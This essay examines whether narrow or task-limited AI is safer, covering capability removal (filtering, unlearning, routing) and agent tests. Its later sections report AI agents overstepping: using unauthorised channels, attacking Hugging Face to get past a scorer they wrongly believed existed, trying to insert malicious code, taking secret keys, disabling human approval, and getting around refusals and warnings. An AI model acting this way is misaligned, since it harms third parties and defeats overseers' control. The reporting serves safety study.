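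Translation is Drexler's clearest example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but it takes in one text, produces another, and stops. If its developers reward it for quality and penalize it for computing time, thinking about anything except the text only lowers its score. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and still do only one narrow job. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about modules, since developers don't have to remove the translator's knowledge of chemistry as long as it uses that knowledge only to translate.

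Drexler also thinks that strong optimisation can make a system safer, because optimising hard for one task tends to strip out whatever the task doesn't need. A car perfected for racing, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Drexler expects this to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and includes penalties for resource use and for effects outside the task. The broomstick's goal was bounded but didn't include any penalties. Such penalties are easy to specify for a translation system, because it outputs only text. For a service that acts in the world, nobody yet has a reliable general formula for penalising outside effects, so Drexler's condition assumes a solution to much of the problem of side effects.

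Drexler responds to instrumental convergence by separating the services that perform tasks from the services that improve them. A translation service doesn't need to make itself more capable, because a separate development service can do that. Developers can collect experience from many self-driving cars, train and test a new version, and send it out, so the version in the car need not be able to learn. Companies already work much like this. Drexler concludes that they would gain very little from an agent that rewrites itself, since a full range of services could already do whatever made such an agent attractive.

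With many services, people can also have one propose a design and a rival look for faults in it. If the services don't change from one use to the next, they can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes, which makes collusion difficult. And if developers could produce a skill only by training a large and worrying general system, they might be able to transfer it to a small system without the knowledge and goals that made the large one dangerous.

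In the strawberry task, one service might predict how proteins fold and another how cells divide. Others could design the next experiment and search for reasons not to run it. People would choose which experiments to run, and none of the services would need the goal of putting two strawberries on a plate.

Someone or something still has to coordinate the narrow systems. If people do it, the project moves at their pace. If a coordinating service does it, that service has to pursue the goal for months, decide what to try next and change the plan when a batch of fruit fails, which is most of what people mean by an agent. The combined system may therefore behave like a general agent even if every part is narrow.

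Drexler accepts that this could happen. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and considers unintended agent-like behaviour a real concern. People may also build agents deliberately, for instance to make as much money as possible, and advanced services would make that easier. He thinks it likely that someone will build an AGI agent unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then people would have powerful services to help them control it, and long experience of services interacting badly. From that experience, they would learn more about faults that appear early and do limited damage than about a system that works well until it becomes powerful, which is the case Soares fears.

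### Whether tools stay tools

In Karnofsky's original proposal, as Gwern quotes it, a tool and an agent differ only in their second step. Both first calculate which action would best serve some goal. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can nearly always choose the tool's second step. But this also means that anyone who has the tool can make it an agent by changing one instruction.

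Gwern expects people to leave out human checks, partly for economic reasons. As an AI gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time. If an AI takes nine hours to design a part and an engineer takes one hour to check it, leaving out the check saves only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it needs about five minutes, while the check still takes an hour. Leaving out the check then makes the process about twelve times as fast.

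When people and computers began to play chess as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Over the following years they let the program do more of the playing and picked from its suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games, and people now contribute little beyond preparing the openings. But everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, whereas a person who checks a new drug also has to judge whether its effects are acceptable. A machine doesn't get better at that judgment by designing better molecules.

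Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as quicker, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1 gram. A system that sees the results of randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand of them to locate the limit to within a thousandth of a gram. A system that chooses the doses can halve the remaining range each time by testing its middle, so it needs only ten tests, because 2^10 = 1,024. For an acceptable error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε).

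A short proof also shows that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This is because an agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool.

This proof compares the best possible system of each kind. It doesn't show how large the difference is or whether people could trust the agent. Several of Gwern's examples are also more limited than the word "agent" suggests. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine is taking an action, but only within its own calculation. AlphaGo generated games to learn from, but afterwards it could still only play Go. A system can therefore use agency to master a domain and remain confined to it, as the narrow-task reply requires. Confinement is harder to arrange for a strawberry AI, whose experiments would take place in a real laboratory.

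Tools may also keep up with agents better than Gwern expects. Much of a modern AI's ability comes from learning to predict large, fixed datasets, and developers can add the ability to act afterwards as a comparatively small addition.

An AI that only gives advice can still lead people to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks for the best plan they can carry out with their own money, energy and influence. The AI is one of the user's resources, and it may be more capable than anyone they could hire, so the best plan may be to put it to work on the goal directly. In Drexler's world, if someone asked a planning service how to run all the other services, it might recommend running them itself. This could happen without any deception, since the advice might be correct.

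Advice can have large effects even if people never hand over control. Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool, doesn't manipulate people to achieve a goal. But a huge number of drivers follow the routes it suggests, so its value footprint includes every street they drive down, and people in many places accuse it and similar apps of making traffic worse.

Drexler and Gwern disagree most about what companies will want. Drexler expects them to prefer tested products for particular jobs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts the opposite, arguing that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. According to Aguirre, major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". That counts against Drexler's forecast, although many of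 these agents do bounded jobs for paying customers and would fit his definition of a service.

### What current proposals limit

Aguirre breaks AGI down into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence). He considers a system most dangerous when it has a high degree of all three. A chess engine is extremely competent but has almost no breadth, while a chatbot that waits for questions has breadth but little autonomy. What he calls Tool AI can be very powerful as long as it doesn't have a high degree of all three and people's control over it matches its power.

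To keep companies away from the combination, Aguirre proposes strict legal liability for anyone who develops such a system, with exemptions for more limited ones. He also proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which regulators could enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But a cap doesn't distinguish narrow systems from general ones, and a very large protein model may use as much computing power as a very large general model.

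In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed giving up autonomy instead of breadth. Their non-agentic "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could tell people how to copy a strawberry, and they would have to decide whether to follow its instructions. However, a system may behave like an agent even if nobody trained it to act. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could act as an agent after learning only to predict text.

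Microsoft puts more weight on breadth. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced in November 2025 that Suleyman would lead a team building superintelligence for specific problems, with real restrictions on autonomy. He thinks a series of systems, each focused on one domain, would be easier to align and contain than a single system without limits. He also says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are.

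Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO reached 85 per cent on the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges for doctors. He puts human doctors at about 20 per cent at most, though he also says that even experts have a pass rate in the low single digits. These are the company's own figures. He calls MAI-DxO an orchestrator, which usually means a program that directs one or more other AI models. If those models are general, MAI-DxO is narrow only in what people use it for.

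Suleyman's other examples are hardly narrow. One is an AI companion for everyone, which would help its user learn, get things done and feel supported. Another is clean energy, which he says includes batteries, fusion, power grids, supply chains and carbon removal. He writes only that Microsoft's systems will "tend towards" single domains, and these examples suggest the tendency is weak.

In October 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a different case for narrow systems in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times. Training a general model to score well at coding, law or mathematics adjusts the whole model, and Acemoglu suspects that each round may distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. He doubts that the trouble with current models is that they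 are too advanced. He proposes giving each domain its own application, with a carefully chosen measure of success. He argues that optimising a model only for legal work, and using it only for that, shouldn't cause broader problems.

Acemoglu presents this as a suspicion, gives no test results for it, and says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Very narrow systems also exploit faulty scores, as the robot with the block and the slot did. But that robot could fool only its own cameras, so narrowness seems to limit how far the damage spreads. Acemoglu considers it more realistic to build each application on part of a general model than to create a separate model for each job. This would lose some of the protection, because the model would still have its other abilities.

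OpenAI has proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes rather than how many domains it covers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, which for the first threshold would mean showing that people can still monitor what the model does. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who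 would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's capability mainly by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. This makes sense for general language models, but chess engines and AlphaFold don't predict text. Someone could build a system like AlphaFold that is superhuman at designing organisms, and it would have no perplexity score to limit. A general model might stay within the limit and still be superhuman at one dangerous skill. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, which would have to catch both cases.

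| Proposal | Breadth | Autonomy | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist genie | Everything except minds | Carries out tasks that people set | No cap |
| Services (Drexler) | Narrow for most services, unlimited for the collection | Bounded tasks | No cap |
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Can be wide | Low if breadth and ability are both high | Capped through computing power |
| Scientist AI | Wide | None | No cap |
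| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Tends towards one domain | Restricted | Superhuman |
| Domain-specific applications (Acemoglu) | One domain each | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Shared limits (OpenAI) | No limit | No specific limit | Capped relative to people |

Capping a system's ability might leave it unable to do a task as hard as copying a strawberry. Taking away its autonomy would leave people to carry out a plan they might not understand. Limiting its breadth is the only one of these three limits that keeps the skill the task needs and drops the rest. But if developers limit only what people use a general model for, an application for biologists may still contain everything the model has learned about persuading people and breaking into computers. To change that, developers would have to remove those abilities from the model or stop it from acquiring them.

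## Removing unneeded capabilities from general models

For some skills, training a strong specialist from the start may not work, so developers might instead train a more general model and remove what they don't need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task in which a network fails to learn a hard skill unless it is also trained on easier ones.

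The network's input is 64 ones and zeros along with four switches. Each switch corresponds to four of the 64 positions, but the network isn't given their locations. When one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of ones in that switch's four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The 16-position task is hard to learn by trial and error because a rule that uses 15 of the right positions and misses the last does no better than chance. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

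Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four easy problems and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard problem within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the hard problem alone, and none learned it. A network that has learned the four small groups probably just combines their four answers. That would explain why networks with a second hidden layer, where the combining could happen, learned much faster than networks with only one.

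Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Nobody knows how much of biology has this structure. But the strawberry task may well have it, since designing an experiment on living cells draws on chemistry, statistics and reading other people's papers. If it does, developers would have to train broadly and leave out or remove whatever the task doesn't need.

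### Filtering the training data

A model can't learn much about a subject that never appears in its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology related to weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

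The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage from about 9 per cent to 5. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

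The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored at chance when they had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues used this format because models can often guess the right answer from a list of options. For example, always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the original four-choice test.

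The models' ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training in absolute terms, but they think the greater obstacle for anyone trying to restore the knowledge may be collecting good text to train on.

But the filtered models still answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. A strawberry AI could presumably search the scientific literature, and its searches might return much of what the filter had kept out. Its developers would therefore have to limit what it can read as well as what it learns in training.

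Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. A useful article may contain one paragraph on a forbidden subject, and a model can learn a lot from a little stray text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, trying to remove medicine while keeping the rest of biology. They either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

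With placeholders, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

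This is good evidence that developers can separate closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already filter their training data in some basic way. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Unlearning and distillation

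A company that already has a general model may not want to train another from scratch. It could instead use unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it does badly on one subject but still does well on the rest. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can retain a capability that its outputs give no sign of. They started with a model of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean, and trained a second model on English only. They then trained the first to imitate the second, on both English and Korean text, until the two gave practically the same outputs. When they afterwards trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. People who test a narrowed model only by asking it questions could easily miss a capability that it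 still has.

The remedy is distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first made the teacher unlearn Korean and then trained a student that started from random numbers. The student learned the teacher's English but no hidden Korean, because the teacher's outputs no longer contained any. In some runs, it later learned Korean almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

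Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. The student starts with

parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + αβ × random noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student begins as an exact copy, hidden Korean and all. With α = 1 it begins as pure noise. Values in between save computing power but leave more of the old knowledge behind. At its strongest setting, this method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

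Lee and colleagues did the same with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. This matters for the narrow-task reply because multiplying is a skill, not just a collection of facts. The separation was imperfect. One unlearning method left the model with 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. A second left it with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and distilling that model gave less durable results.

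### Putting knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also choose during training which part of a network will store what it learns about a subject. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust parameters throughout the network after each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments so that examples about a chosen subject mainly change a reserved part of the network, which they delete after training.

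The method can work even when people label only some of the relevant text. In one test, Cloud and colleagues reserved a single position in a model's internal signals for the word "California". That position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had routed those words there. They suggest that once part of a network becomes useful for a subject, the network uses it for related text and has less need to learn the subject elsewhere.

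Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, its remaining Spanish ability was about that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

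They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, the reserved part consisted of one of 32 attention heads (which pass information between words) and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. The table shows how much biology text each version needed to match an ordinary model at biology.

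| Method | Tokens of biology needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Routing was as durable as the strict filter, and it kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed. But models trained with routing learned everything else more slowly, as if they had been trained with about 5 per cent less computing power. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, since their models are far smaller than the leading ones and they measured only how well the models predicted text.

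*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) reports a later, larger experiment that gave an 800-million-parameter model four add-on modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network learns from it only half the time. The operator can later switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible combinations.

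Removing selected capabilities from a general model is close to what a developer of a task-directed AI would want. Most experiments of this kind remove some part of biology or medicine to prevent misuse, but the strawberry task needs biology. With modules, the same model could run with virology on and cybersecurity off. In models of up to five billion parameters, this method gave results close to those of data filtering, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

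How much a model loses depends on how much the removed subject shares with everything else. Roland and colleagues report this as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same skill / its full training.

In a test with children's stories, a model with its module for stories about deadlines switched off had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, which means that it still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. Even a model that had never seen any story labelled as being about deadlines scored 0.65. A model can presumably learn most of what it needs to follow a story about a deadline from other stories.

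### Pruning a general model down to a specialist

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little to the wanted task. It would be ideal for making a specialist if each skill had its own place in the network. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two hard skills of the kind described above. They deleted the units that mattered least to one skill, stopping when performance on that skill began to get worse. The other skill often partly returned after a little retraining. How entangled the two skills were depended on each network's random starting values.

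An extra round of training on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty that pushes whole groups of parameters towards zero, allowed much more of the network to be pruned. Afterwards, the other skill could no longer be recovered at all.

In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, into a Python programming specialist. Pruning the model and then retraining it reached a given level of skill with much less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Random deletion should have done more harm if the model had a distinct Python region.

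Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned models could do. Their experiment therefore shows how to shrink a general model while keeping it good at Python, but it doesn't show that the pruned models were narrow.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies more often specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one job. But Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

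*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of its test answers that counted as misaligned from zero to 40.7 per cent. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal signals in a direction that had represented honesty in the original model partly reversed the misalignment, reducing the share of misaligned answers to 24.2 per cent with one technique and 20.8 per cent with another.

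In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow fine-tuning, some test questions bring out much more bad behaviour than others. They predicted part of this pattern from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning, so the outcome seems to depend partly on the general model developers start with. They also varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task, but found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

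These results show that training a general model on a narrow set of examples can change it more broadly, but not that every kind of specialisation is harmful. Insecure code and risky financial data are bad examples to learn from, and the model may have generalised from them to how it treats people. Fine-tuning on careful laboratory notes might not have this effect. The results therefore give only limited support to Acemoglu's suspicion that ordinary training for high scores distorts a model elsewhere. They also have little bearing on AlphaFold, which never learned to answer general questions.

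### Knowledge and general abilities

Developers can largely identify the text that teaches a model subjects such as virology, Korean and medicine. But the narrow-task reply also requires limits on abilities that don't belong to any one subject, such as making long plans and predicting what people will do. An AI needs those abilities to stop people from switching it off or to persuade someone to give it more equipment.

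O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. Planning looks even harder to filter out, because recipes, novels and software manuals all describe people taking steps towards a goal. Nearly everything people write also contains some evidence of how they think. A filter for human motives would therefore have to remove almost all the documents, whereas one for weapons-related biology could drop 8 per cent.

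Routing has a similar problem, because someone has to choose which examples go to the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues wrote that developers might want to control the capacity for deception, but they described finding the right data for localising broad capabilities as an open problem. They also accepted that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

None of the experiments above removed planning or the modelling of people and then tested the model on a hard task. The arithmetic experiment comes fairly close, since it removed a skill, but multiplication is much more contained than planning. Cloud and colleagues also tried routing behaviour in a gridworld with two kinds of target square, diamonds and ghosts. They trained a separate module for reaching each kind, then used only the diamond module, and the agent headed for diamonds. This worked even when the researchers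 could see which kind of square the agent had reached in only a small fraction of training rounds. The agent lost its tendency to seek ghosts but could still find its way across the grid.

Separating a system's goals from its ability to pursue goals could be useful in its own right, and it may be the more realistic aim. A strawberry AI has to plan months of experiments, so its developers can't remove planning altogether. They need it to plan about cells but not about the people who might interrupt it.

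Whether that is possible depends on how a general model's intelligence is organized, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. The model may consist of many separate mechanisms for particular jobs, in which case developers should be able to extract the ones they want. Or its intelligence may come from a single algorithm, much as Yudkowsky argues that skills in different domains come from shared machinery. It could then be very hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. The results so far fit a mixture of the two. Small models can lose medical knowledge and keep their knowledge of biology, but researchers could not find a separate part of Llama for Python.

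If planning turns out to use the same machinery across subjects, removing an AI's knowledge of some subjects will still reduce the harm it can do, but won't confine it to its task. A strawberry AI with its cybersecurity module switched off might be unable to break into the laboratory's computers but still able to work out which technician would give it a password.

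## Whether present systems stay within their tasks

An AI may have abilities that its task doesn't need and never use them. Present AI agents give some evidence of how often this happens, because they are general models that people use for bounded tasks, such as repairing a program or sending an email.

An agent can leave its task in several ways. It may use unauthorised means, as when an AI told to copy a strawberry takes equipment from the laboratory next door. It may act on people or systems not mentioned in the task. It may also carry on after reaching the goal or concluding that the goal is impossible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, says an agent is cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In July 2026 AISI said that every model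 it had tested on cybersecurity attempted to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began that same month, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each one, the agent has to retrieve hidden text from a target program by exploiting one particular weakness, and the instructions told the agents to use no other. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken that way.

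Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened next. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

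The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercises were scored. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had used the wrong method, and they hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive for each. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking shared equipment or login details more generally.

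Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a forbidden way to work out the hidden text for any of the exercises. They could have had full marks just by submitting that text, because OpenAI's scorer did not read their records. They wrongly believed that it did, and broke into another company's systems to get past this nonexistent check. Like Bostrom's AI with its million paperclips, they could not be sure of success, but they had a specific false belief, not just a trace of doubt.

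Their recorded reasoning shows that many knew they were overstepping. One agent wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so.

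Some agents also gave up their own tasks to help the others. They ran risky experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might show the rest how to cheat. A researcher at OpenAI pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behavior. Giving each agent a small task did not keep the group's activity small.

These findings call for some caution. Wijk and colleagues relied on Sol for much of their analysis, and they warn that it may have presented the agents' reasoning too charitably. The number of agents that joined the attack is also a poor measure of how often agents overstep. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, for example, the 700 that joined would be 3.5 per cent, and the others may have kept to the rules or cheated in some other way. The conditions were also unusual, because many tasks were impossible, some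 agents could run for days, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards.

### Two tests by AISI

AISI had its own incident at the end of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

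| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

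Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21 per cent of its runs. That figure is hard to generalise from, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly.

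AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where other language models simulate the internet and the agent cannot reach any real systems. The agent faces a difficult security exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and someone appears to have left internet access on by accident. AISI looks for supply-chain attacks, in which the agent plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

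The wording of a task can greatly affect whether a model stays within it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes an earlier set of AISI's results. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, Astra overstepped in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. This is probably the year's most encouraging result for the narrow-task reply, because one clearer instruction prevented nearly all the overstepping. But a ban on using the internet is easy to think of and write down, and the owner of the Outcome Pump would have needed a great many such rules.

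The same tests bear on Yudkowsky's point that a task-directed AI can ask questions. Asking is not much of a safeguard if the AI doesn't wait for an answer. Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it had recognised the messages as automated.

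### Ordinary work

Security exercises reward an agent for breaking into things, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. The best figures for that come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. A simulator provided the results of any tool use. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

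Astra received 34 flags of grade 3, or 0.063 per cent, and Sol received 73, or 0.135 per cent. Neither received a grade 4. So in more than 99.8 per cent of these tasks, the monitor flagged nothing serious from either model. Milder flags were far more common, at 13.62 per cent for Astra and 19.46 per cent for Sol, but they include faults that have little to do with scope, such as exaggerating how well the work went.

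The serious cases look like small versions of the July incidents. One user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. Another user wanted a helper that would run every hour and repair failing code checks. Astra set one up, gave it every permission available and turned off the step in which a person approves each action. In both cases Astra pursued the right goal by means that nobody had authorised.

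OpenAI also tested the models in situations designed to tempt them. The table sets these results beside the rates for ordinary coding.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Serious flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Harmful unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| An automatic reviewer has refused an action | Retrying it or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
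| A warning or an access limit is in the way | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking tasks with a planted shortcut | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

The rates range from almost nothing to more than half, so no single figure describes how often agents leave their tasks. The office figures are for agents told when to stop and get the user's approval. Without those instructions, Sol's rate was 18.8 per cent and Astra's was 3.4 per cent. Every office task could be completed safely, whereas OpenAI chose the hacking tasks because they were the hardest in ExploitGym, and Astra solved only 1.3 per cent of them legitimately.

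Astra did better than Sol in all of OpenAI's comparisons here and worse in AISI's. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that this would be expected if OpenAI had trained away particular misbehaviours one at a time without removing their cause. The post partly relies on the claim that mild flags were about as common for both models, which doesn't match OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also says it built the tests with the reviewer and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. That makes the simplest version of the criticism unlikely. Still, whatever Astra learned about respecting limits did not carry over reliably to AISI's simulation. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in some of its tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and points to the office and coding tasks,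 where Astra still sometimes failed.

### Rewarding one step at a time

One possible remedy is to change how agents learn. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely in future if it led to reward. In the ordinary version, an action gets credit for everything that follows it:

credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T,

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. An early action that achieves nothing by itself, such as looking around for other agents' messages, becomes more likely if it eventually helps the agent pass a test. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If the boards helped them score well, ordinary reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit.

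Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, proposed an alternative in 2025 called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces all the later rewards with a judgement made at the time:

credit for step t = r_t + A_t.

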